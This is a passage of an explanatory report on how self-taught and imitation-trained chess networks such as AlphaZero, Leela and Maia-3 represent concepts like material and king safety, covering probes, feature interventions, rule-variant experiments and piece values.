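*v* ≈ tanh(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₅*d*₅ + *b*)

where the *d*s are the differences in piece counts, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1. After 128,000 training steps, the weights for the pieces, divided by the weight for the pawn, come close to the conventional values.

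This is weak evidence about how AlphaZero works internally, because the fit uses only its outputs. Any two systems that give the same evaluations get the same piece weights. Pav got roughly conventional values from game results alone. AlphaZero's value function learns to predict the results of its games, so once it is accurate, fitting it to piece counts should give similar values.

The fit does show agreement about what the pieces are worth. The conventional values come from games between people, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing itself and soon played far better than people do. A bishop could have turned out to be worth twice as much at that level. Apparently it isn't, which is evidence against the idea that the conventional values merely reflect human weaknesses. But the fit gives little evidence about whether AlphaZero has anything like a teacher's concept of material.

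The researchers then replaced the piece counts with six broader scores from Stockfish: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Space counts the safe squares that knights and bishops can use in the central part of a player's own half of the board. They divided each score by its standard deviation, so that its weight shows how much AlphaZero's evaluation changes when the score changes by a typical amount.

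In the 2021 report, material matters from 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility matter from 32,000. For the 2022 version, McGrath and colleagues averaged over three training runs and found that material and space already have detectable weights at 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility become detectable after 8,000 steps but grow substantially only from 32,000. The 2021 figures therefore mark when these concepts become important rather than when they first appear. Imbalance never matters much.

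The order makes sense if king safety belongs to the structure of the game. An extra queen helps even a very weak player, but an exposed king is a serious problem only against someone who knows how to attack it, so king safety would become a useful predictor only once the games had reached a certain standard. However, the same order could appear because king safety is a more complicated function of the board and takes longer to learn, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

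### Kramnik reads the games

Kramnik approached the question by looking at how AlphaZero played. The researchers staged games between successive checkpoints at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, and gave him 100 games from each pairing. He wrote his assessments before seeing the measurements. The later version always dominated. At 32,000 steps it won all 100 games against its predecessor, and at 64,000 it won 79, drew 20 and lost one. (For the last pairing, the published figures are 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80.)

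In Kramnik's view, the version at 16,000 steps had a crude idea of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. By 32,000 steps, this problem was mostly gone. The next improvement was in king safety. The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted its opponent's sacrifices, survived the attack and won with the extra material.

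This agrees well with the value fit, where material also comes before king safety. It's useful evidence because Kramnik wasn't working from Stockfish's list and was describing play, not activations. But he could only describe the games in a grandmaster's terms, so if AlphaZero had also improved in a way chess players have no word for, he would probably have missed it or called it something else.

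Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics (short forcing sequences) before positional play. To check this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, all considered equal, and the researchers ran 1,000 games from each set for each pair of checkpoints. The 64,000-step version led the 32,000-step one by 365 Elo points (the standard measure of playing strength) in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. For the next pair of checkpoints, the leads were 152 and 123. The differences are in the direction Kramnik expected but small, and the researchers call the evidence circumstantial.

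### Objections to the probes

The probes could find only the concepts on a list that people wrote. The scores flatten after about ten layers, which suggests that the list leaves out a lot. McGrath and colleagues say the remaining layers may be choosing moves or computing features that are not on the list. It is therefore much safer to claim that many human concepts can be found in AlphaZero than that most of its concepts are human.

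A probe can also score well by relying on something correlated with the concept. In games between people, a king tends to be in more danger while the queens are on the board. If a network recorded only the presence of queens, and perhaps the number of pieces near each king, a probe might still predict Stockfish's king-safety score fairly well. Testing the probe on new positions wouldn't reveal that the network lacked the concept, because the same correlation holds there. A harder test would use positions chosen so that the correlation doesn't hold.

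The researchers concede that a probe cannot distinguish a concept from a close correlate. They argue from comparisons instead. Because the probes are simple and are all trained the same way, a sharp jump in the score between two checkpoints or two layers must reflect something the network has computed. In the 2022 version, they describe *r*² as a measure of how much information the network makes accessible to a reader who can use only linear functions. That interpretation is sound, but it does not establish that the network has the concept.

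Low probe scores are also ambiguous. Stockfish's score for threats depends on which threats exist and how much each one matters, so a probe could predict it poorly because AlphaZero does not detect the threats or because it weights them differently than Stockfish does. The second explanation seems more likely here, because the probes for particular threats, such as a capture of the queen or a mate in one, score well.

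Finally, a network can contain information that doesn't affect its moves. The researchers say that their method finds correlation, not causation. Their best indirect evidence that the network uses the concepts is timing. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the policy went from treating all opening moves about equally to favouring standard ones. The combined probability of four well-known replies to the advance of White's king's pawn rose from 20% to 80%, at about the same time as many concept scores were rising. But a network that is improving this fast gets better at nearly everything at once, so the timing is weak evidence that one change caused the other.

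### Looking without a list

To avoid relying on their own list of concepts, McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which doesn't use any chess concepts. At each layer, AlphaZero's network has 256 activations for every square of the board. The technique finds a small set of patterns, called factors, that approximate these activations when added together in different amounts. The researchers used 36 factors per layer, 720 in total, and looked at where on the board each factor was active.

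Some factors were easy to interpret. One in the first layer marks squares that a player can reach by moving up to three squares in one diagonal direction. One in the third layer seems to count the enemy pieces that can move to each square, which would help work out exchanges. Another appears to mark good moves for the player, such as taking an undefended queen.

It is reassuring that the method found these factors without being told to look for them. However, the agreement with human concepts may come from the rules. Where a piece can move and how many pieces attack a square both follow from a short calculation on the rules, and none of the factors the researchers highlight resembles king safety. People also chose the interpretations by looking at a sample of positions, and the researchers say that an interpretation needs a quantitative test before it is treated as definitive. They couldn't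 explain most of the factors in the later layers. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, have since searched for concepts outside human knowledge.

### Which features drive the moves?

McGrath and colleagues did not release AlphaZero's network, so outsiders have mostly studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Leela learns from games it plays against itself. Its recent networks are transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which treats the 64 squares somewhat like 64 words in a sentence. Components called attention heads can pass information directly between any two squares, so information about a bishop can reach the far side of the board in one step.

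Maia-3 uses the same design, but it learned from human games on Lichess to predict the move a person would play, which it does correctly 57.1% of the time. Monroe and colleagues report that their architecture learns features for forks and pins, along with less familiar patterns. A network trained on human games could have picked up such features from the players, so only the self-taught networks can show that a system found them independently.

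Each piece of information in these networks belongs to a square, so researchers can intervene quite precisely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied one such method, activation patching, to Leela. The experimenter runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, for example with one piece removed. Copying the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run shows how much the choice of move depended on that square. Jenner and colleagues had used this method on tactical puzzles in 2024 and found that the square where the player's move after next would land had an unusually large effect. This is direct evidence that the network uses the information it represents, at least for future moves.

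In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow a decision through a whole Leela network, also trained by self-play. A single activation in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for each layer that imitates it using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They extracted these features from positions in human games, guessed what each one responded to, and tested some of the guesses by writing them as rules.

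| What the feature seems to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares a friendly bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| An enemy piece that a friendly pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active. The rules fit features for pieces and their movements very well, but fit features for tactics less well. The mate-threat feature is active in only a tenth of the cases that fit its rule, perhaps because the network divides mate threats into several kinds.

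The most useful part of the study concerns a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela's network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. The researchers then changed individual features to see the effect.

The mate works because a bishop on d3 supports the queen. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from d3 to h7 in three features, the probability of the mating move fell to 23.4%. A stronger intervention on the same features reduced it to 0.7%. They also switched on a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook at h7, although no rook defended that square. The probability fell to 9.3%, as expected if the network takes the defender into account.

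The third intervention turned off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2. This raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, even though the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Lin and colleagues think the network had given too much weight to defensive considerations around the pawn and so preferred a more cautious move.

This last experiment is especially convincing because its result can be checked without the risk of putting the network into an unrealistic state. Taking the pawn off the board and running the network normally gives 91.7%, almost the same as turning off the feature. The other two interventions have no such check. The evidence also comes mainly from one position, although the researchers describe several others, and Lin and colleagues could not interpret all the features they found.

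Most of the features in this account concern where pieces can move, what they attack and what they defend. Experts think about these things, and the network uses them to choose moves. But all of them follow from the rules by a short calculation, so finding them in the network doesn't show that self-play leads to the concepts that took people centuries of play to develop.

Maia-3 shows how hard it is to say where a concept is in a network. It takes a player's rating as one of its inputs, so researchers can change its level of play without changing its weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) used positions where a piece could fork the king and queen. Litman switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the network's support for the fork changed. He then averaged the depth of the heads,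 counting those with larger effects more heavily.

As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks in an eight-layer network. It also moved deeper for other moves, including blunders, but by much less. Part of the effect seems specific to forks. In altered positions, the shift was 0.40 layers when the knight only gave check and 0.34 when it only attacked the queen, compared with 0.86 for the full fork in the same set. Litman takes this as a hint that the network treats a fork as more than a check plus an attack on the queen. However, an attention head isn't a concept, and one head can serve many purposes. If the results hold up, statements such as "the network computes forks in layer four" may be true only at one level of play.

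### From threats to safety

King safety is a better candidate than forks for a concept that comes from the structure of the game. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied its role in another self-taught Leela network, with 15 layers. They found which moves the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, then had these cut-off versions play each other. Their strength rose from 351 Elo at the input to 1,082 after eleven layers, then jumped to 2,268 by the end.

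To see what the moves at each layer had in common, the researchers used Stockfish 8's concepts in a new way. For a concept *c* and a position *s*, they computed

Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) × [*c*(*s* after *m*) − *c*(*s*)]

where the sum runs over all legal moves *m*, and π(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to each. If Δ*c* is positive for king safety, the layer's moves tend to make the player's king safer. This measures the network's choices directly, so it avoids the problem of information that sits unused. It still depends on Stockfish's list.

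The early and middle layers tend to favour aggressive moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The later layers give increasing weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This shift usually helps, since the later layers play much better chess, but in thousands of tactical puzzles a middle layer ranked the right move first and the final output did not. The right move was often a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move. In nearly half of these puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

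Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety was overriding the network's solutions. They found the direction of change in the activations that most increased the network's preference for reducing enemy threats, then shifted the activations the opposite way in one of the last layers. With this change, the network solved 92.4% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%. The same change recovered 71.7% of a separate set of puzzles that the network had solved and then lost. Shifting the activations in random directions helped far less.

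This is the closest anyone has come to showing that a self-taught network uses something like an expert's idea of safety. But the researchers defined the direction by its effect on the moves, so pushing along it was bound to make the network's play more or less cautious. They didn't find a representation of king safety in the network, and they acknowledge that Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever the network has learned. The same push also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore lost solutions. A network with its own notion of caution that usually matched Stockfish's would probably respond similarly.

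## What happens to the concepts when a rule is changed?

AlphaZero, Leela and Maia-3 all learned ordinary chess, so studying their networks can't show which rules a concept depends on. That requires changing a rule and training the system again. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) did this nine times in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. They wanted to find more appealing forms of chess, since professionals draw many of their games and prepare long stretches of them at home. Kramnik, who took part, had already been promoting chess without castling.

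### Nine variants of chess

Two of the variants restrict castling, either for the whole game or for the first ten moves. Five change how pawns move. In Torpedo chess a pawn can advance two squares from anywhere, and in Semi-torpedo only from its starting row and the next one. Pawn-back lets pawns retreat one square, Pawn-sideways lets them step left or right, and Pawn one square removes the option to advance two squares. In Self-capture chess, players can capture their own pieces. Stalemate=win changes stalemate, where a player isn't in check but has no legal move, from a draw to a loss for that player.

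Each network started from random parameters and trained for a million steps with the same settings. The researchers didn't tune the settings for each game, and they had no outside opponents to measure the networks against, so they had to assume the networks were about equally strong. The networks did use the new moves. Sideways steps made up 11.4% of all moves in Pawn-sideways chess, and 94% of Torpedo games included at least one of the new double steps.

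To estimate piece values, the researchers had each network play 10,000 games against itself at one second a move, with some randomness in the first ten moves on each side so that the games differed. They then fitted the same piece-count formula as McGrath and colleagues, but to the results of the games instead of the value function. Five of the ten sets of values, with the pawn at 1, are:

| | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
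|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |
| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| No-castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |

### Stronger pawns

In Torpedo and Pawn-sideways chess, every other piece loses value against the pawn. A knight moves as it did before, so the pawn has probably become stronger. If so, the other pieces should keep their values relative to one another, and they mostly do. With the knight set at 3, the bishop is worth 3.3 in all three games, and the queen is worth 9.3 in classical chess, 9.5 in Torpedo and 9.9 in Pawn-sideways. The rook varies more, at 5.5, 4.8 and 5.0 respectively. AlphaZero's play also reflects the new values. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiments, reports that AlphaZero often gives up a knight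 or bishop for two pawns in Pawn-sideways chess, which is normally a bad trade under the classical rules.

A mobility calculation correctly predicts the direction of the change in a pawn's value if it includes moves that don't capture. The old count that makes a pawn worth exactly a third of a knight includes only the squares a pawn attacks. Apart from en passant, none of these variants changes how a pawn captures, so that count predicts no change. If we add the squares a pawn can move to without capturing, the average on an empty board, over the 48 squares where a pawn can stand, is 2.92 for an ordinary pawn, 3.58 for a Torpedo pawn and 4.67 for one that can step sideways. The table compares the changes this predicts with the changes in AlphaZero's games, measured against the knight. We calculated both columns ourselves.

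| | Change in the pawn's value, from counting squares | Change in AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn-sideways | +60% | +69% |
| Torpedo | +23% | +36% |
| Pawn-back | +29% | +15% |
| Semi-torpedo | +6% | +12% |
| Pawn one square | −6% | +3% |

This is quite good for a calculation that takes a few minutes, but we chose it already knowing the results. It also makes an ordinary pawn worth more than half a knight, so it is much more accurate for the changes than for the starting values.

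Its two largest errors probably both come from counting a step backwards as much as a step forwards. It therefore predicts that Pawn-back helps pawns more than Torpedo does, but in AlphaZero's games pawns gained more than twice as much from Torpedo as from Pawn-back. A forward step brings the pawn closer to promotion, and in 28.7% of Torpedo games a pawn promoted with a double step. We could give forward moves extra weight, but the rules don't determine how much.

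### The rook's odd behaviour

Counting squares predicts that piece values will stay the same in Stalemate=win and No-castling, where the pieces move as usual. The knight, bishop and queen change in value by at most 6%, but the rook loses 15% of its value in Stalemate=win and 11% in No-castling.

One possible explanation for the No-castling result is that rooks may take longer to join the game, because castling no longer brings one out of the corner. An empty-board count would miss this delay. The Stalemate=win result is harder to explain. Pawns might be worth more because an extra pawn now wins some endgames that used to end in stalemate. But that would lower the values of all the other pieces by the same percentage, and the knight's value falls by only 3%.

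The published values are only weak evidence here. They have no error bars, and Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating them as a gold standard. The researchers also don't report classical values from a second training run, which would show how much the values vary when the rules stay the same. The rook is worth less than in classical chess in all nine variants, including Self-capture (5.34) and Pawn one square (5.36), where there is no obvious reason for a drop. The simplest explanation is that the classical figure of 5.63 is too high. The conventional value is 5, and Pav got 4.6 from human games.

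Another set of experiments gives some idea of how noisy these piece values are. In *Finding the value of pieces*, a blogger called ubdip fitted a similar formula to 100,000 positions from games played by Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants, and got 4.93 for the rook in ordinary chess. In *Comments on piece values*, ubdip doubled the sample and split it by the number of pieces on the board. The rook's value was 4.01 with more than 16 pieces left and 4.65 with fewer. Adding games in which each side had swapped a knight or bishop for a piece that moves like a king raised the 4.01 to 4.57. If changing the sample of games can shift the rook's value by half a pawn, its fall of 0.6 in No-castling might be mostly noise, and even its fall of 0.9 in Stalemate=win isn't certain to be real. Several training runs for each variant would settle the matter.

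### What Kramnik saw in the games

Kramnik also studied slower games from each variant, played at one minute a move. He says that permanent weaknesses disappear in Pawn-sideways chess, where pawns can step sideways and regroup. In ordinary chess a pawn can leave its file only by capturing, so a pawn with no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files may be hard to defend for the rest of the game. A program could still count these isolated pawns in Pawn-sideways chess, but the count should be a much weaker guide to who is winning.

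A careful reader could have predicted this from the rules. The effect on the Chigorin Defence, a slightly inferior but playable opening for Black in classical chess, would have been much harder to predict. White won every game against it in a small sample of slow Pawn-sideways games, through a lasting strategic advantage rather than a quick tactic. Pawn-back chess lets pawns retreat, and Kramnik found that this surprisingly allows more aggressive play, because players can push their pawns early and bring them back if they need to guard a weak square.

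The researchers could use the rules of No-castling to argue for two opposite predictions. Exposed kings might encourage attacks, or they might make players cautious, since an attacker's own king would be exposed too. In AlphaZero's games, No-castling was one of the four variants with the fewest draws, and Kramnik describes both sides attacking while their kings are still in danger. King safety remains important, but players have to achieve it in slower ways.

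Kramnik found that Stalemate=win changes little outside the endgame. The results agree, since it produced only 2.4% fewer draws than classical chess at one second a move and 0.8% fewer at one minute. Tomašev and colleagues also compared the openings, using the average of

log *p*(*s*) − log *q*(*s*)

over many sequences *s* of opening moves. Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of the sequence according to the policy trained on the variant, and *q*(*s*) is its probability according to the classical policy. The result is 2.5 for Stalemate=win, 13.2 for No-castling and 20.3 for Pawn one square. A value of 2.5 means that a typical opening is about 12 times likelier under the variant's own policy, which is a small difference when spread over 20 half-moves. Even that may be due to retraining, because two networks trained on ordinary chess can also prefer different openings.

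### Changing what a capture does

In all nine of these variants, capturing an enemy piece has the same effect as in ordinary chess. In Crazyhouse, a captured piece changes sides, and the player who took it can later drop it on an empty square. In Atomic chess, a capture destroys the captured piece, the piece that took it and everything on the neighbouring squares except pawns. Because pieces otherwise move as usual, counting squares again predicts almost no change in their values. ubdip's games between engines show very large changes:

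| | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.16 | 3.28 | 4.93 | 9.82 |
| Crazyhouse | 1.73 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Atomic | 1.53 | 1.92 | 2.72 | 5.57 |

A 60% drop in the queen's value is too large to be noise, but the exact figures depend on the method. Pav, using human games, also finds that the knight loses the most value in Atomic chess, but puts the queen at about 10 pawns. Part of the gap exists because Pav counts passed pawns separately, which lowers the value of an ordinary pawn. Even under ordinary rules, when Pav removed pieces from the starting position and had Stockfish play itself, the queen was worth only 4.9 pawns. It is therefore safest to compare variants only within one study.

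A defender of the rules explanation could say that counting squares is the wrong calculation for these games. In Crazyhouse, a captured piece can return on almost any empty square whatever its type, so differences in movement should matter less. In Atomic chess, pawns survive nearby explosions, while a queen is lost the first time it captures anything. These arguments correctly predict the direction of the change in piece values, but not its size. The usual rule of thumb for Crazyhouse values the knight, bishop and rook at 2 and the queen at 4. These values are close to ubdip's except for the rook, but they come from people who play the game rather than from the rules alone.

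Counting squares clearly works in one case, the rook's early value in Horde chess. White starts with 36 pawns against Black's normal army, so only 12 of the 64 squares are empty. With the knight set at 3 points, Betza's formula for crowded boards gives the rook 2.4. In Pav's data, the rook is worth 2.7 between moves 5 and 10 and rises to 5.1 by moves 45 to 50, when there is more room. But the same formula gives the queen 4.4, about half its value of 8.9 in the early positions.

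### When the aim is to lose

The most drastic change is to reverse the aim of the game, as suicide chess does. Droste and Fürnkranz (2008) used self-play to learn piece values for suicide chess and two other variants, Crazyhouse and Atomic. The learned values were very different from those of ordinary chess, and programs generally played better with them than with the values in earlier programs and publications.

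In suicide chess, players must capture whenever they can, and the king is an ordinary piece. According to *Suicide Chess Rules*, the side with fewer pieces wins if the game ends in stalemate, so a player who has lost every piece wins. Lichess has a closely related variant called Antichess, in which players win when they have no legal move left, usually because they have lost all their pieces.

Pav fitted about 1.6 million positions from human Antichess games and estimated the value of each piece in rating points as −49 for a pawn, −38 for a knight, −58 for a bishop, −51 for a rook, −67 for a queen and +2 for a king. Every piece except the king is a liability, but the queen is only 1.4 times as bad as a pawn, whereas simply reversing the ordinary chess values would make it by far the worst piece. An extra queen is worth about 650 points in ordinary chess, so material also matters far less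 in Antichess, and the position matters more.

The signs also change during the game. An extra rook is worth −80 between moves 5 and 10, about zero around move 30, and +98 by moves 45 to 50. The bishop rises from −68 to +21, while the knight falls from −38 to −101. Early on, the opponent can force a long-range piece into one capture after another. On an emptier board, that piece usually has a safe move, while a player with only pawns or a knight may have no good choice. But mobility isn't the whole explanation, because the queen is still a liability late in the game.

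Human players seem to have worked out much of this themselves. A guide to losing chess on The Chess Variant Pages calls the value of the pieces "too fluctuating to be expressed mathematically". Stanislav Goldovski, whose summary appears in the guide, considered the rook the best piece in the endgame, though liable to become a "loose cannon", and the knight very bad because it is too immobile. Both judgements fit Pav's figures.

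### Probing networks trained on smaller boards

These studies measured games, whereas *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2022) examined networks that had taught themselves chess on 4×5 and 6×6 boards. This is a milder test than Antichess because the aim was still checkmate. Hammersborg and Strümke trained probes for four yes-or-no concepts: having more material, being able to capture the enemy queen, having a checkmate available and being in check.

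In the 4×5 network, material appeared first, then threats to the queen, and then mating attacks. This resembles the order in AlphaZero, where material also came early. Surprisingly, the probe could detect check only weakly throughout training, even though the rules define it. Yet the network drew almost all its games against itself, and Hammersborg and Strümke had calculated from the full tree of possible games that a draw is the correct result.

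The 6×6 network did learn to represent check. Hammersborg and Strümke think the board explains the difference, because the ratio of legal to illegal moves is lower on the smaller board. But the 6×6 network was also larger, had extra connections that carry information past some of its layers, and trained on 200,000 games instead of 25,000. Any of these could be the reason. Probes could also detect material and available mates in the 6×6 network before training, so detecting those two concepts is not evidence that the network learned them. Training networks of the same design on both boards would be a much cleaner comparison.

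### Could anyone have predicted the new values?

Changing the rules shows that concepts depend on them. When pawns get more moves, other pieces are worth fewer pawns, and when the aim is to lose, an extra queen becomes a burden. But both main explanations predict these changes. To show that the rules are enough by themselves, someone would have to calculate the new values before looking at any games.

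Pav came fairly close to this by making predictions for each variant before the results. Several were right, including that pieces are worth less in Atomic chess and pawns are relatively stronger, and that most values are negative in Antichess, where the king does better than the other pieces. But Pav also expected moving first to give White a significant advantage in Antichess, because a large computer search had proved that White can force a win. In human games the advantage is only about 13 rating points, about the same as in ordinary chess and far below the 44 points in Atomic, because people can't look far enough ahead to use the forced win. The correct predictions were also about the signs and rankings of values, not their sizes, and Pav already had some idea of how people play these games.

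Recovering the order of piece values from games seems to require very little playing skill. ubdip had Stockfish play ordinary chess with its normal search but a completely random evaluation, so it had no information about what any piece was worth. Values fitted to the results still put the pieces in the right order, with the knight at 1.83, the bishop at 2.18, the rook at 3.56 and the queen at 5.09. The engine did slightly favour mobility, because a search that picks the best of many random scores tends to favour positions with more moves. The queen reached 9.8 only when ubdip used games between engines that could evaluate positions properly.

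## What happens when the rules stay the same but the training changes?

Changing a rule also changes the positions a system trains on, so comparing the variants can't isolate the effect of training. The reverse experiment keeps the rules of chess and changes how a system learns the game. If the rules alone fixed the concepts, every strong learner should end up with the same ones. We would expect nearly the same result if the concepts came from the structure of the game, so agreement wouldn't show which explanation is right. Disagreement between equally strong systems would be more informative, because it would suggest that the difference came from the learner, the training positions or the measurement.

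### Four runs of AlphaZero

The smallest change is to train the same system again from different random parameters. McGrath and colleagues did this four times and compared the policies in the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's third move brings out a bishop to attack a knight. Black's main replies are to bring out the other knight, which is called the Berlin Defence, or to move the a-pawn one square to challenge the bishop.

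| Probability of Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Defence | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Advance of the a-pawn | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| The two main replies together | 94.7% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Two of the runs almost always play the Berlin and the other two almost never do. Yet McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the main replies, and the last row shows that all four runs agree on which two moves are worth playing.

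AlphaZero's training method probably explains the split. The search and the policy reinforce each other, so if two moves are equally good, a small early lead for one of them can keep growing. The value function can give both moves the same score. Systems can therefore come to evaluate positions similarly but still choose different moves, so comparing moves alone will make them look more different than they are.

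Concepts are functions of the position, so they are closer to evaluations than to choices of move. The probes also gave very similar results in a second run. But all these runs shared an architecture, a search method and training settings that the researchers had picked for playing strength, so a more demanding test needs a different kind of learner.

### AlphaZero's history and ours

People learned chess very differently from AlphaZero, and they left records. McGrath and colleagues compared White's first move over AlphaZero's training with White's first move in human games since the fifteenth century. They measured the spread of choices by their entropy, which is low when nearly every game starts the same way and high when many moves are about equally common:

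*H* = −Σ *p*(*m*) log₂ *p*(*m*)

Here *p*(*m*) is the share of move *m*, and the result is in bits. White has 20 legal first moves, so an even spread gives log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, which is where AlphaZero started. After a million training steps, the value had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three runs. In human play, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when almost everyone began by advancing the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

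An entropy of *H* bits is equivalent to an even choice among 2ᴴ moves. By this measure, AlphaZero's choice narrowed from 20 moves to about seven or eight, while people's widened from 1.3 to 3.7.

AlphaZero and human players moved in opposite directions partly because they started from different places. A random network plays bad first moves as often as good ones, so training can only narrow its choices. The first recorded human players already had a good first move and mostly stuck to it. The figures also measure different things. AlphaZero's come from its policy, which keeps some probability on every first move because it learns from games where moves are chosen with deliberate randomness. The human figures count moves that people actually played.

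The early human record is also small, with only 135 games from 1400 to 1800. For the period after 1970, the researchers took games between the highest-rated players, some of whom could prepare with computers. The most important limitation for this report is that the comparison leaves out the middlegame and the endgame, since players who open with different centre pawns can still have the same idea of king safety.

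For a long time players thought the Berlin Defence slightly worse for Black than the a-pawn advance, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Some AlphaZero runs also came to prefer the Berlin, and did so quickly once they had learned the basics. Since human players and AlphaZero learn very differently, their both finding the Berlin is some evidence that its soundness comes from the structure of the game. This only suggests that the Berlin is playable, though. Other runs settled on the a-pawn advance, so AlphaZero's results don't support Kramnik's preference for the Berlin over it.

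### Learning from Stockfish instead of self-play

A larger change is to drop self-play. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16. They had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates of the player's chance of winning. Their network receives a position and a move, and predicts which of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100% contains Stockfish's estimate. To choose a move, it scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, with no further search.

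The largest network has 270 million parameters. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. Only 1.33% of the puzzles Ruoss and colleagues tested it on started from a position in the training set.

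However, this network depends on human chess. Its training positions came from games between people, and its labels came from Stockfish 16, whose own neural network learned from the estimates of an earlier version that used human heuristics. Finding human concepts in it would therefore be much less surprising than not finding them, and would be weak evidence that a machine can discover them alone.

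### Six concepts on a shuffled board

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) claim in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that something close to this happens. They probed the 270-million-parameter network for six strategic concepts in standard chess and in Chess960. Chess960 shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces, so memorised openings are useless, but strategic ideas such as controlling the centre still apply.

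The standard positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. One concept is the knight outpost, an advanced square where a pawn protects the knight and enemy pawns can't drive it away.

The researchers tried three kinds of probe. The most accurate uses a small set of activations whose weighted sum should be higher when the concept is present. Its accuracy is shown below. Guessing should give about 50%, since the probes learn from pairs of positions, one with the concept and one without.

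| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance of a, b or c pawns | 83.29% | 76.53% | 74.20% |
| Advance of f, g or h pawns | 84.60% | 75.83% | 68.65% |
| Control of the centre | 77.19% | 72.91% | 74.60% |
| Knight outposts | 83.60% | 72.36% | 72.49% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.33% | 71.25% | 65.61% |
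| Pawn play in the centre | 85.68% | 74.59% | 76.46% |
| Average | 82.1% | 73.9% | 72.0% |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concepts. They describe the drop between the first two columns as 10–20%, but across three probes and six concepts, only four of the 18 drops exceed ten percentage points, and the largest is 11.7. For control of the centre, one of the other probes loses just 1.5 points. Even after the drop, the best probe does far better than guessing, so much of what it learned from standard chess carries over.

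### Did the probe fail, or the network?

A probe picks up whatever separates its training examples. If most of the outposts in the standard positions arise from a few common openings, the probe could score well by recognising the pawn formations of those openings. It would then do worse in Chess960, where those formations are rarer, even if the network represented outposts equally well in both games.

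The last column of the table is a better test of the network because its probe was trained on Chess960 positions. If the network represented the concepts in a different form in Chess960, a new probe should find them and accuracy should recover. Accuracy doesn't recover, which is a point in favour of Lomasov and colleagues.

The new probe had only 32 examples of each concept from which to learn the weights of 1,024 activations, because there were 40 examples of each and a fifth were held back for testing in each round. A probe with so little data might do badly on any network. Training a probe on only 32 standard positions per concept would test this. If its accuracy also fell to about 72%, the drop would be due to the lack of data and not the shuffled pieces.

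Training on both kinds of position together brings the average back to 82.8%, but the test positions are then mixed too, so this figure doesn't show the accuracy on Chess960 alone. Different experts chose the positions for the two games, and they may have meant slightly different things by "control of the centre".

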